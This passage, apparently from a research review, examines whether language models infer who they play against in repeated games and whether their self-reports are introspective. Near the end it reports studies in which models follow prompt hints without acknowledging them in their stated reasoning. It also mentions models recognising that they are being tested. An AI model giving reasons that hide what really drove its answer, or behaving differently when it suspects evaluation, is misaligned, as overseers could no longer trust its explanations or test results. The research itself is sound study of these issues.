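The formula also gives how many points a model loses by not adapting. Qwen's partner in the shuffled condition must have cooperated in all 100 rounds, and an agent without memory can't retaliate, so Qwen would have earned 400 points by always defecting, instead of 300. Phi would have earned 298 instead of 248.

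The experiment apparently had only one run for each model and condition, since Gao and Raffo describe each trial as 100 rounds and suggest independent runs as future work. They report no significance tests because the data did not meet the tests' assumptions. If all 100 rounds were independent, the standard error of Gemma's five-point drop would be about four points, so chance could easily explain it. Phi's 22-point rise would then be harder to attribute to chance, but the rounds of one game depend on each other, and a few early defections can affect all the later rounds.

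The experiment is fairly good evidence that Qwen, Gemma and Falcon cooperated by default, since they did so nearly all the time in both conditions. It is weak evidence about whether Llama and Phi responded to the matching rule. All five models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### Correct answers with unchanged play

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with their play, but it varied the risk of loss rather than how players were matched. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the total doesn't reach 120 units, all players lose whatever they have left with probability p. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20, with ten games per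 condition.

If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk. That is worth 36 units on average at a risk of 10%, which makes contributing a poor choice, but only 4 at a risk of 90%. In separate calls, the researchers asked which of these two strategies pays more. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually answered correctly, switching their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions stayed at about 20 units regardless of the risk.

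The models may have been playing for a different goal. The basic prompt didn't state a player's goal, and it called the pool a "climate account" that the group "must" fill. In another condition, the researchers used neutral wording and told each model that only its own cash payoff mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 at both. The researchers note that a player who strongly dislikes risk might also contribute at 10%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, though, the lack of a stated goal seems to have caused much of the gap between its answers and its play. A tester who compares fixed with shuffled partners should therefore state the goal in both prompts.

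### Responding to the other players' moves

A model that makes little use of a stated fact may still respond strongly to what the others do. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always contributed the same amount, either 0, 2 or 4 units a round. The model did not know about the scripts but could see the players' moves. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions. The stated level of risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%. A player making the best response would have given risk about half the weight.

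Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sensibly paid almost nothing more once further payments could no longer affect the result. Grok 4.20 wasted another 16 units per game by paying into a pool that the generous partners had already filled. A test of matching must therefore keep the partner's moves the same in both conditions, because those moves could easily have more influence than the sentence about matching.

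A model's play can differ between fixed and changing partners even when the model has no information about the difference. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment in which each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once. In one condition the neighbors stay the same, and in the other the program rewires the network every round. The study used a regular network of 625 players with about four neighbors each and an irregular network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbors each.

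| Average cooperation | Same neighbors | Rewired every round |
|---|---|---|
| People, regular network | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4, regular network | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| People, irregular network | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4, irregular network | 31.4% | 36.1% |

On the regular network, Llama 4 cooperated less when its neighbors changed, just as people did. On the irregular network, cooperation rose. The drop on the regular network must come from the moves the agents happened to see, or from chance, since most conditions had a single run. The agents couldn't have been adapting to the rewiring itself, because the printed prompts don't mention it and list the neighbors' choices from only the previous round, so an agent can't compare one set of neighbors with the next. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do show that Llama 4's choices depended on how many neighbors had just cooperated, often more steeply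 than people's choices did.

### How Llama 3.1 moves in the naming game

The naming game offers more detailed evidence about individual moves. Flint Ashery and colleagues published the probability that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would choose each name in its first three games, when the only names were Q and M.

| The agent's history | What it does next | If it last played Q | If it last played M |
|---|---|---|---|
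| One success | Repeats | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| One failure | Switches | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Two successes | Repeats | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| A success, then a failure | Switches | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A failure, a switch, then a success | Repeats | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| A failure, a switch, then another failure | Switches back | 84.8% | 45.1% |

On average, the agent repeats a name after a first success 99.4% of the time and switches after a first failure 97.3% of the time. In nearly every case, it copies its partner's last choice. The exception is the last row, where an agent that has just failed with M slightly prefers to keep M.

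The temperature of 0.5 makes these habits look stronger than the model's underlying preferences. At temperature 1, the same scores would make the model switch about 79% of the time after a success and about 70% after a failure, instead of 93.6% and 84.1%.

Instruction training also seems to matter. The version of Llama 3.1 without it repeated a successful name only about 58% of the time and switched after a failure about 44% of the time. That test used random strings as names, so the comparison isn't exact, but a tester should still take answers and moves from the same version of a model.

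The row with a success followed by a failure is the most informative about partners. Suppose the agent matched on M, then failed to match because the other player chose Q. If it always has the same partner, that partner has switched to Q, and it makes sense to follow. If partners are shuffled, the agent has seen one player choose M and one choose Q, which gives it no reason to prefer either name. An agent that switches 84% of the time is behaving more like a player with a single partner. But it might also switch this often because it copies the latest move or believes the group is shifting towards Q.

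### The same habit in a pair and in a group

Suppose first that two of these agents really are fixed partners. One plays Q, the other plays M, and they fail. There is a 95% chance that both switch, which only swaps their names, so they fail again. In the third round, the agent that last played M stays with it 54.9% of the time, and the other switches to M 84.8% of the time. The chance that they match is

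0.549 × 0.848 + 0.451 × 0.152 ≈ 0.53,

and most of these matches are on M. Once they match, both have a strong tendency to repeat. The habit works well for a pair.

Suppose four agents have the same habit and the program changes the pairs. In the following sequence, all four end up using one name.

| Round | Pairing | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 and 2 | M and M | Success |
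| 1 | Agents 3 and 4 | Q and M | Failure |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 3 | M and M | Success |
| 2 | Agents 2 and 4 | M and Q | Failure |
| 3 | Any pairing | All four choose M | Success |

In round 2, it is very likely that agents 1 and 2 repeat their successful name and that agents 3 and 4 each copy the partner they failed with. In round 3, agents 1 and 3 almost certainly choose M because they have just matched on it. Agent 4 switches to M 84.8% of the time, but agent 2 stays with M only 15.9% of the time after its failure. Together, these figures give about a 13% chance that all four choose M in round 3. In the most common alternative, agent 2 switches to Q and the other three choose M.

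Agent 2's lapse is essential, because two players who both switch after a failure only swap names, whereas the group moves towards agreement when only one of them switches. Two agents who have just failed are more likely to both choose M next than to both choose Q. The chances are 15% for M and 5% for Q if each agent had one success before the failure, and 47% and 7% after two failures in a row, as in the fixed pair.

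The same imbalance appears in larger groups. When the early histories are equally common, the share of agents that choose M is 50.8% in the first game, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. More agents then have successes with M in their histories, which makes the choice of M still more likely and helps explain why M won every run.

Agents can reach agreement without knowing they are in a group. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, each agent only looks up its history in a stored list of 1,365 histories and draws a word with the recorded probability. Nearly all of the groups reached agreement, even with thousands of agents. The main exceptions were large Llama groups with two of the word pairs. The model may have represented a population when it produced the probabilities, but the groups could agree without it doing so.

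Agreement doesn't even require a reward. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) describes agents that each hold a probability for every label. One agent says a label drawn from its probabilities x, and the listener moves its own a small step α towards the label y that it heard:

new x = (1 − α)x + αy.

With two labels, even odds and α = 0.1, a listener that hears "Cat" becomes 55% likely to say "Cat". Its next listener is slightly more likely to hear "Cat" as a result. Because the agents exchange single labels, these chance differences build up until all the agents use the same label. Nothing would change if they started from even odds and exchanged their full probabilities. Only the listener learns in this version, so two agents can't cancel each other out by swapping labels. Tanaka also found that groups of 24 GPT-4o agents agreed on a label with no reward and no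 initial preference.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a prompt with no reward, no goal of agreement and no information about the other agents. They mixed three models of different strength in each group, including Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and started each model with its own meaningless label. The groups most often settled on the strongest model's label, although its agents also drifted at first towards a mixture of all three. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the strongest model's influence to a greater tendency to amplify the majority in its own memory, which again doesn't involve any representation of the group.

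Group agreement is therefore no evidence that an agent has understood how agents are matched. Agents could reach agreement whether they correctly believe they are in a population, think they each have only one partner, or have no view on the question.

### Whether the models follow the strategy they describe

In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues claim that models "do not rigidly adopt the locally optimal strategy they return when meta-prompted". They inferred this from the groups' agreement, but the move probabilities from their original study allow a more direct test.

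The strategy comes from the GPT-4.1 answer that Barrie and Törnberg printed, and it has two parts. The first is to repeat a successful action in the next round. In its early games, Llama 3.1 does this 99.4% of the time after one success and between 98.9% and 99.9% of the time after two, so the claim is wrong about this part. The model nearly always follows the advice, at least until its later preference for M leads whole groups to abandon Q.

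The second part is to "lock in" to the first successful choice for the rest of the game. Llama 3.1 plainly doesn't do this, because a single failure after a success makes it switch 93.6% or 84.1% of the time. The claim is right here, and the individual moves are better evidence for it than the group's agreement.

GPT-4.1 was describing two rational players who have found a match and both have reason to keep it. In that game, a failure after a success shouldn't happen, so the answer contains no advice about how to respond to one. In a shuffled group, such failures happen often, because the next partner may have matched on a different name with someone else. A model could therefore sincerely recommend staying with a name that matched and still switch after a failure without contradicting itself.

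The advice and the moves also come from different models. Neither team published GPT-4.1's moves in the naming game. For their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for the best move after a success, but not after a success followed by a failure. To test whether Llama follows its own strategy, they would need to ask it about the second case under both matching rules and compare its answers with its moves under the same two prompts.

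## Testing whether a model can work out whom it faces

When the prompt doesn't describe the other player, a model can rely only on the history. Flint Ashery and colleagues left this case for later work. The closest studies so far hide the other player's strategy and measure how well a model infers it. The number of players is always clear in these studies, so they concern only the kind of opponent the model faces. Their methods would still work for a test of fixed and shuffled partners.

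### From the history to a payoff

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some programs follow simple rules, such as repeating a winning move. Others have explicit beliefs. The simplest of these learns how often the model chooses each action, and more sophisticated ones reason about an opponent who is learning about them.

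Before each round, the researchers can read two numbers from such a program: the probability that it will choose action 1, and the probability it gives to the model choosing action 1. The model sees only the past moves and its own points. To do well by reasoning about its opponent, it has to complete a chain:

history → forecast of the opponent's move → best reply → payoff

Suppose the model is the seeker and forecasts a 70% chance of action 1. Its best reply is action 1, which earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average if the forecast is right. A forecast of 51% leads to the same reply and the same payoff, so the payoff is a poor measure of the forecast's quality. Xie and colleagues therefore score each separately, comparing forecasts with the program's true probability, replies with the best available action, and payoffs with those from other matches.

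A model can make a prediction and still fail to identify the best reply to it. In one set of matches, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote down a prediction, a best reply and a move. The move always matched the stated best reply, but when the model was the seeker, that reply suited its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds. Payoffs can also rise without good predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the opponent's choice in a different two-player game, then selected the best reply to that prediction. This raised the average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance.

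Xie and colleagues ran 20 live matches of 50 rounds for each condition. Against the most sophisticated of the main opponents, having to state a prediction and a best reply before moving raised GPT-5.4's score as the hider by 9.0 points a match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as the seeker rose by only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

### Using a belief and inferring one

The researchers measured forecasts on recorded histories of ten rounds so that the model's own moves could not change what it saw next. They left out the first round, which leaves nine decisions per match. The last column of the table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

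| Model and condition | Matches | Decisions | Mean squared error of the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked for a forecast | 24 | 216 | 0.064 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4, also asked for the opponent's belief | 24 | 216 | 0.059 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, given its own belief report | 6 | 54 | 0.043 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, given the opponent's true belief | 6 | 54 | 0.015 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, opponent described | 60 | 540 | 0.012 | 11 |
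| Qwen2.5-7B, description withheld | 60 | 540 | 0.052 | 23 |

Asking GPT-5.4 to also report the opponent's belief did not reliably improve its forecasts; the interval for the difference includes zero. Its belief reports were less accurate than answering 50% every time. A predictor trained on other matches of the same game had a typical forecast error of 14 points, so the histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted.

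Giving GPT-5.4 the true belief helped much more. It chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), compared with 36 of 54 (66.7%) when given its own belief report. It did worse with beliefs shuffled from other matches than with true ones, so the content mattered. But using a correct belief is easy in this game. A hiding opponent avoids the action it expects from the seeker, and a seeking opponent chooses the action it expects from the hider, so in either role the model should do whatever the opponent doesn't expect. GPT-5.4 may have followed that rule without deeper reasoning about its opponent.

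The Qwen model had been given extra training to predict opponents from a description and a history, so withholding the description also gave it an unfamiliar prompt. This may explain part of the larger error. Xie and colleagues tested this by continuing the training with the description missing from half the examples. The resulting model's error on histories alone was 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with every description included. Its error with a description was only 0.009, so most of the gap remained.

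These results come from one game with two actions. The experiment with true beliefs had only six matches, one for each combination of role and opponent, so its 54 decisions are far from independent. This experiment is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can use a belief it is given, and the 24-match experiment is moderate evidence that the model infers such beliefs poorly from ten rounds or fewer.

Other researchers have looked inside the model for its guess about the opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a model play the prisoner's dilemma against five strategies that the prompt never named. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the study estimated the probability the model gave to each strategy. In one example, the opponent always cooperated, and once the model had settled on that as the opponent's strategy, its probability of defecting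 rose sharply, as it should against a player who never retaliates.

### Opponents described in words or known from their moves

*Level-k reasoning* describes how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other player. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses games designed so that players at different levels of reasoning make different moves. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 more for naming exactly two less than the other, or 8 more for naming exactly one less. A level-0 player names the largest number, 70. A level-1 player responds to 70 with 68, a level-2 player responds to 68 with 66, and a level-3 player responds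 to 66 with 64. A model facing a level-3 opponent should therefore name 62.

The experiment covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with 20 repetitions for each game and opponent level. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's reasoning or gave its level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of the four models' accuracy, using the histories with the least random variation.

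| Game | Opponent described | 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number from 50 to 70 | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| A related game for five players in a ring | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| Auction in which both players pay their bids | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Demanding a share of 20 points | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the prompt described the opponent, the models usually computed each best reply correctly, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps. Sonnet typically stopped one level short against the more sophisticated opponents.

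Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when a model must infer the opponent from its moves. However, their scoring could explain most of the drop in the last two games. The opponents in the histories sometimes depart from their usual move, but the scoring counts only the best reply to the usual move as correct.

In the auction, the higher bidder wins 12 points, and level 0 bids nothing. By the formula that generated the histories, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. The scoring counts only a bid of 2 as correct, because it beats a bid of 1. But a bid of 3 earns more on average against this opponent, 8.1 points compared with 7.4. The same calculation for all ten opponents shows that a player who knew their exact bidding probabilities and always made the best reply would be scored as correct against only one of them, and within one level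 against nine. The models were correct in 10% to 18% of trials and within one level in 78% to 90%, so they may have responded to the histories almost perfectly.

The problem is worse in the demand game. Against a level-1 opponent, the accepted answer of 18 earns 5.9 points on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. These averages use the opponent's exact probabilities, and the best reply to a sample of 30 moves can differ slightly. The two conditions also use different level-0 opponents, since the described opponent always makes the same move and the one in the histories moves at random. The study is therefore weak evidence that models infer opponents poorly. It also shows that a tester has to calculate the correct answer from the same history the model sees.

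Sohail and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did well against opponents whose level of reasoning it had to infer. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, it played 40 rounds against a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. It scored higher than people at every level, and its scores were higher against more sophisticated opponents. The researchers inferred what GPT-5 expected of its opponent by fitting a mathematical model of reasoning to its moves, rather than by asking it. Each GPT-5 game had only one type of opponent, so the results don't show whether it would notice if the type changed during play.

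### Noticing a changed strategy

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 established strategies. In a separate experiment, the opponent switched strategies mid-game, for example from cooperation to defection. They report that the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4.

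These numbers are hard to interpret. Recovery is a poor measure of whether a player noticed the switch, because a player who correctly understands that the opponent now always defects should not return to cooperating. The paper also gives a recovery time of 2.1 rounds for games where the opponent never switched. The abstract and results describe the models as faster than people, but the introduction describes them as slower. The paper doesn't name the models, and there were only ten human participants.

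The paper's reported average payoff of 4.25 points a round is also inconsistent with a cooperation rate of 81.4%. Cooperation earns at most 3 points a round and defection at most 5, so a player who cooperates that often can average no more than 3.4. The experiment is at best weak evidence that models respond to a change of strategy, and since nobody asked them, it doesn't show what they thought had changed.

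Tests without an opponent suggest how a model might be slow to adjust after a change. In a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, most of the models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds, while people made fewer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a model 1,000 numbers that averaged 300, then numbers that averaged 700. The model's estimate of the average adjusted quickly, but its uncertainty took longer to settle. A model might therefore predict a new partner's moves fairly well before it is confident that anything has changed.

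### A test that switches from fixed to shuffled partners

The missing test would start a naming game with a fixed partner, switch to shuffled partners without announcing it, and ask for a probability after every round. The prompt has to say that such a switch is possible, or there is no agreed starting point for calculating the correct answer. It could read:

> Player 1 plays 20 rounds. In each round, Player 1 and a partner pick F or J without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Player 1 starts with a fixed partner. Before each later round, the computer has a 5% chance of switching to drawing a new partner from a large group every round. It doesn't announce the switch and never switches back. A player keeps the same letter from one round to the next 95% of the time. Half of the group plays F and half plays J.

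The history lists every round so far, because a list of only the last five would soon leave out the evidence from before the switch. After each round, the tester asks a copy of the model for the probability that the computer has started drawing new partners.

The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, with an extra term for the chance h that the switch happens before the next round:

odds after the round = (odds before the round + h) / (1 − h) × likelihood ratio

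With h = 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 if the partner's letter changes and 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 if it stays the same. In both histories in the table, the partner picks F in each of the first ten rounds. After that, one history comes from shuffled partners and the other from a fixed partner who changes letters once.

| After round | Switch before round 11 | Calculated probability | No switch | Calculated probability |
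|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | F | 6% | F | 6% |
| 11 | J | 54% | J | 54% |
| 12 | J | 40% | J | 40% |
| 13 | F | 88% | J | 29% |
| 14 | J | 99% | J | 20% |

The two histories are identical until round 13, so the correct answers are also identical until then. A model that answers 95% after round 11 has overreacted, even if the program has switched.

The tester needs histories with and without a switch, and the switches should come at different points. Thirty of each would take 1,200 calls for each model. A useful comparison is a player who ignores the letters and uses only the 5% chance of a switch, which gives 40% after round 11 and 49% after round 14. If the model's answers are further from the calculated probabilities than these figures are, the model has gained nothing from the history.

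The size of each change in belief also matters. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how closely a model's changes in belief about its opponent matched the calculated changes. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using both the models' answers and estimates from their internal activity. Agreement declined as the games went on, and later changes tended to be too small. If this also happens in the naming game, models will notice an early switch more easily than a late one.

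The sentence about players keeping their letters is essential. Without it, the letters from an evenly split group could also come from the same partner, now choosing at random. A model that noticed the change could then reasonably attribute it to a new strategy instead of new partners.

To check whether the model can use the answer, the tester can reuse the comparison from the hide-and-seek study. One copy of the model receives the calculated probability and chooses a letter, and another chooses from the history alone. The group should be uneven for this part, with three-quarters playing J, for example, so that the best letter depends on the matching. The tester then has to recalculate the likelihood ratios.

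The tester can also run a version that doesn't mention the possible switch and asks an open question about who Player 1 is playing with. The answers can't be compared with a calculated probability, but they would show whether the model considers new partners without a hint. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found that models' prediction errors came mostly from wrong assumptions about the situation, and less from faulty updating. If the same is true here, a model could follow the calculation closely when the prompt mentions a switch, and still describe one unchanging partner when it doesn't.

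## What a model's report about its situation is evidence of

A model's answer of "one player" may come from the prompt, from a textbook in its training data, or from a tendency to agree with the question. The same answer supports different conclusions about how the model will play, depending on where it came from.

### Six ways to reach the same answer

| How the model reaches its answer | Observation that would show this |
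|---|---|
| It reads the matching rule in the prompt | The answer changes when only that rule changes, even in an invented game |
| It recalls a known game | The answer follows the textbook version when the prompt describes something else |
| It works out the structure only because of the question | Its play adapts to the matching after the question, but not without it |
| It agrees with a cue in the question | The answer reverses when the tester reverses the cue |
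| It takes the question for a test | The answer changes when the tester removes the signs of a test but leaves the game alone |
| It reports a view that already guided its play | Altering that view inside the network changes both its answers and the moves it makes without a question |

The rows can overlap, since a model may read the rule, form a view of its partner and then use that view to play. A single answer to a single prompt is compatible with nearly all of them. The 40 answers in the 2025 reply came from one description and one wording, with no game running, so they are compatible with every row except the last, which requires play.

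Recall is easiest to test with a game that papers usually describe in one way. Most papers on the naming game concern populations, so a tester could use the term "naming game" in a prompt that clearly describes one fixed partner. A model that still answers "a population" is relying on the literature more than on the prompt.

It is harder to rule out that the model recognizes it is being tested, because a question about the rules looks like a test item however the tester words it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Introspection* that such recognition increasingly complicates assessments of leading models.

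### Questions about the game and questions about the model

A model can answer the question "Does Player 1's partner change between rounds?" from the game's text alone. It needs *introspection*, the ability to report on its own internal states, to properly answer "Did you assume a new partner when you picked J?" because that question is about its own processing.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report introspection only if it matches what the model does and arises from the process it describes. A report can match what the model does without arising from that process. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it learned to do so in training, without inspecting anything.

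Lindsey adds that the causal path has to stay inside the model. A model that reads its own earlier output and draws a conclusion is doing what any reader could do. In the naming game, the model writes a reason after every letter. If a tester shows the model that reason and then asks why it chose the letter, the answer may only summarize that reason.

A related condition is *privileged access*. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) counts a report as introspection only if it depends on something that the input alone doesn't reveal. In a game, a tester can check this by giving a second model the same prompt and asking it to predict the first model's moves. If the second model predicts them as well as the first model predicts its own, the self-report adds nothing to what the prompt already shows.

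*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed. In one study, researchers trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behavior better than a second model trained on records of it. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

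### Experiments that plant a thought

A network's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can change these numbers without changing the text, so they can ask about an internal state they already know.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations, in work first published in 2025. He recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an "injected thought". With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own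 output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a bias towards yes explained the whole effect in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for questions about the injection, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did better when yes wasn't a possible answer, correctly identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88% of the time.

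*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with public weights. Both models often detected that a concept had been injected but seldom identified the concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The model seems to have noticed something unusual and then guessed what it was.

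*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections in Google's Gemma 3 27B to components that normally promote the answer "no" and that an injection suppresses. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected far more injections but also raised some false alarms.

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects it and names the concept | False alarms |
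|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama are the highest found at any injection depth, and they exclude incoherent answers. They also include some agreement with the wording of the question. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

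To test what the models detect, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" to the options, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect only a general sensitivity to irregularity.

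The same problem could affect a test of fixed and shuffled partners. A model may notice that a history looks odd and choose "the partner changed" because no other option mentions a change. A tester can add the option "the same partner changed strategy" and include histories that fit each answer. For example, five Fs followed by five Js look like one player who switched, while a mixture of Fs and Js looks more like draws from a group in which some members play F and others play J. The tester would also have to state in the prompt that fixed players rarely change letters.

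### Information that a model has but does not report

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening turn of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. With a plain question, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. The information was present under both prompts, since the researchers could read it from the network's later layers before it faded near the output.

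The effect of the wording was unpredictable. The same explanation lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Asking Qwen vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection accurately.

Training may not remove gaps between a model's internal states and its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected state, labeled pain, that changed a model's behavior and that a classifier could still detect at the point where the model forms its answer. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but no way of asking that they tried produced more reports of it than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

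*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) suggests one reason for this. In its experiments, one part of the network controlled whether the model reported an injection at all. With that part switched off, supplying the location of the injection wasn't enough to make the model report it.

If a model never mentions a population, that is weak evidence that its network contains no information about one. Asking about a task's multi-agent structure is easier in one respect, because the model can find the answer in the text and doesn't have to detect a foreign signal. But training may have taught it to deny having partners or beliefs of its own, especially when the question addresses it as "you". Asking about Player 1 instead avoids this problem.

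### When choices and reports share a cause

The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues is closer to a game, because it compares what a model chooses with what it says about its choices. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. The researchers then estimated the preferences from the model's choices and asked the model to state them in a separate context, without seeing those choices.

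The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could accurately describe how it chose. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only about 0.25 with its reports. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it on reports. A tester who looked only at the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger change in the reports.

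Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character, with accurate reports in one model and inaccurate reports in the other. For each model, they estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate reports, where 1 means identical patterns. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

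This is good evidence that choices and reports can come to depend on the same parts of a network. But the models had specially trained preferences, and the similarity separates the two groups only on average, so it may not classify every model correctly. The accurate reports also appeared only in large models. Models in the same family with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices, but their reports tended to contradict those choices.

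### Whether stated reasons mention the real cause

Another line of research changes something in the prompt that can influence the model's answer and checks whether the model mentions it. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favors a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. A second model then judges whether the first model's written reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in earlier studies of this kind, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

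A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated this test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. All 30 still followed some wrong hints, and all acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. The median difference was 34 percentage points. Some models might have found the right answer without the hint, so the team removed the questions that a model sometimes got right on its own. The median difference shrank to 19 points, but every model still showed one. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, yet they rarely mentioned those hints.

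These rates depend on the judge. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and there were no correct labels to show which was right. The newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full version mentions. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that the honesty of such reasoning varies with the task as well as the model, so a rate from exam questions may not apply to games.

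The design would carry over easily because the naming game already requires a reason with every letter. The sentence about matching would replace the hint. Suppose that changing this sentence to describe a population instead of a fixed partner changes the preferred letter for 30 of 100 histories, and that the reasons mention the partner in 12 of those 30 cases. The reasons would then mention a cause of the choice in 40% of the cases where the sentence affected it. The tester needs to run each history several times to establish the preferred letter, or random variation will look like an effect of the sentence.

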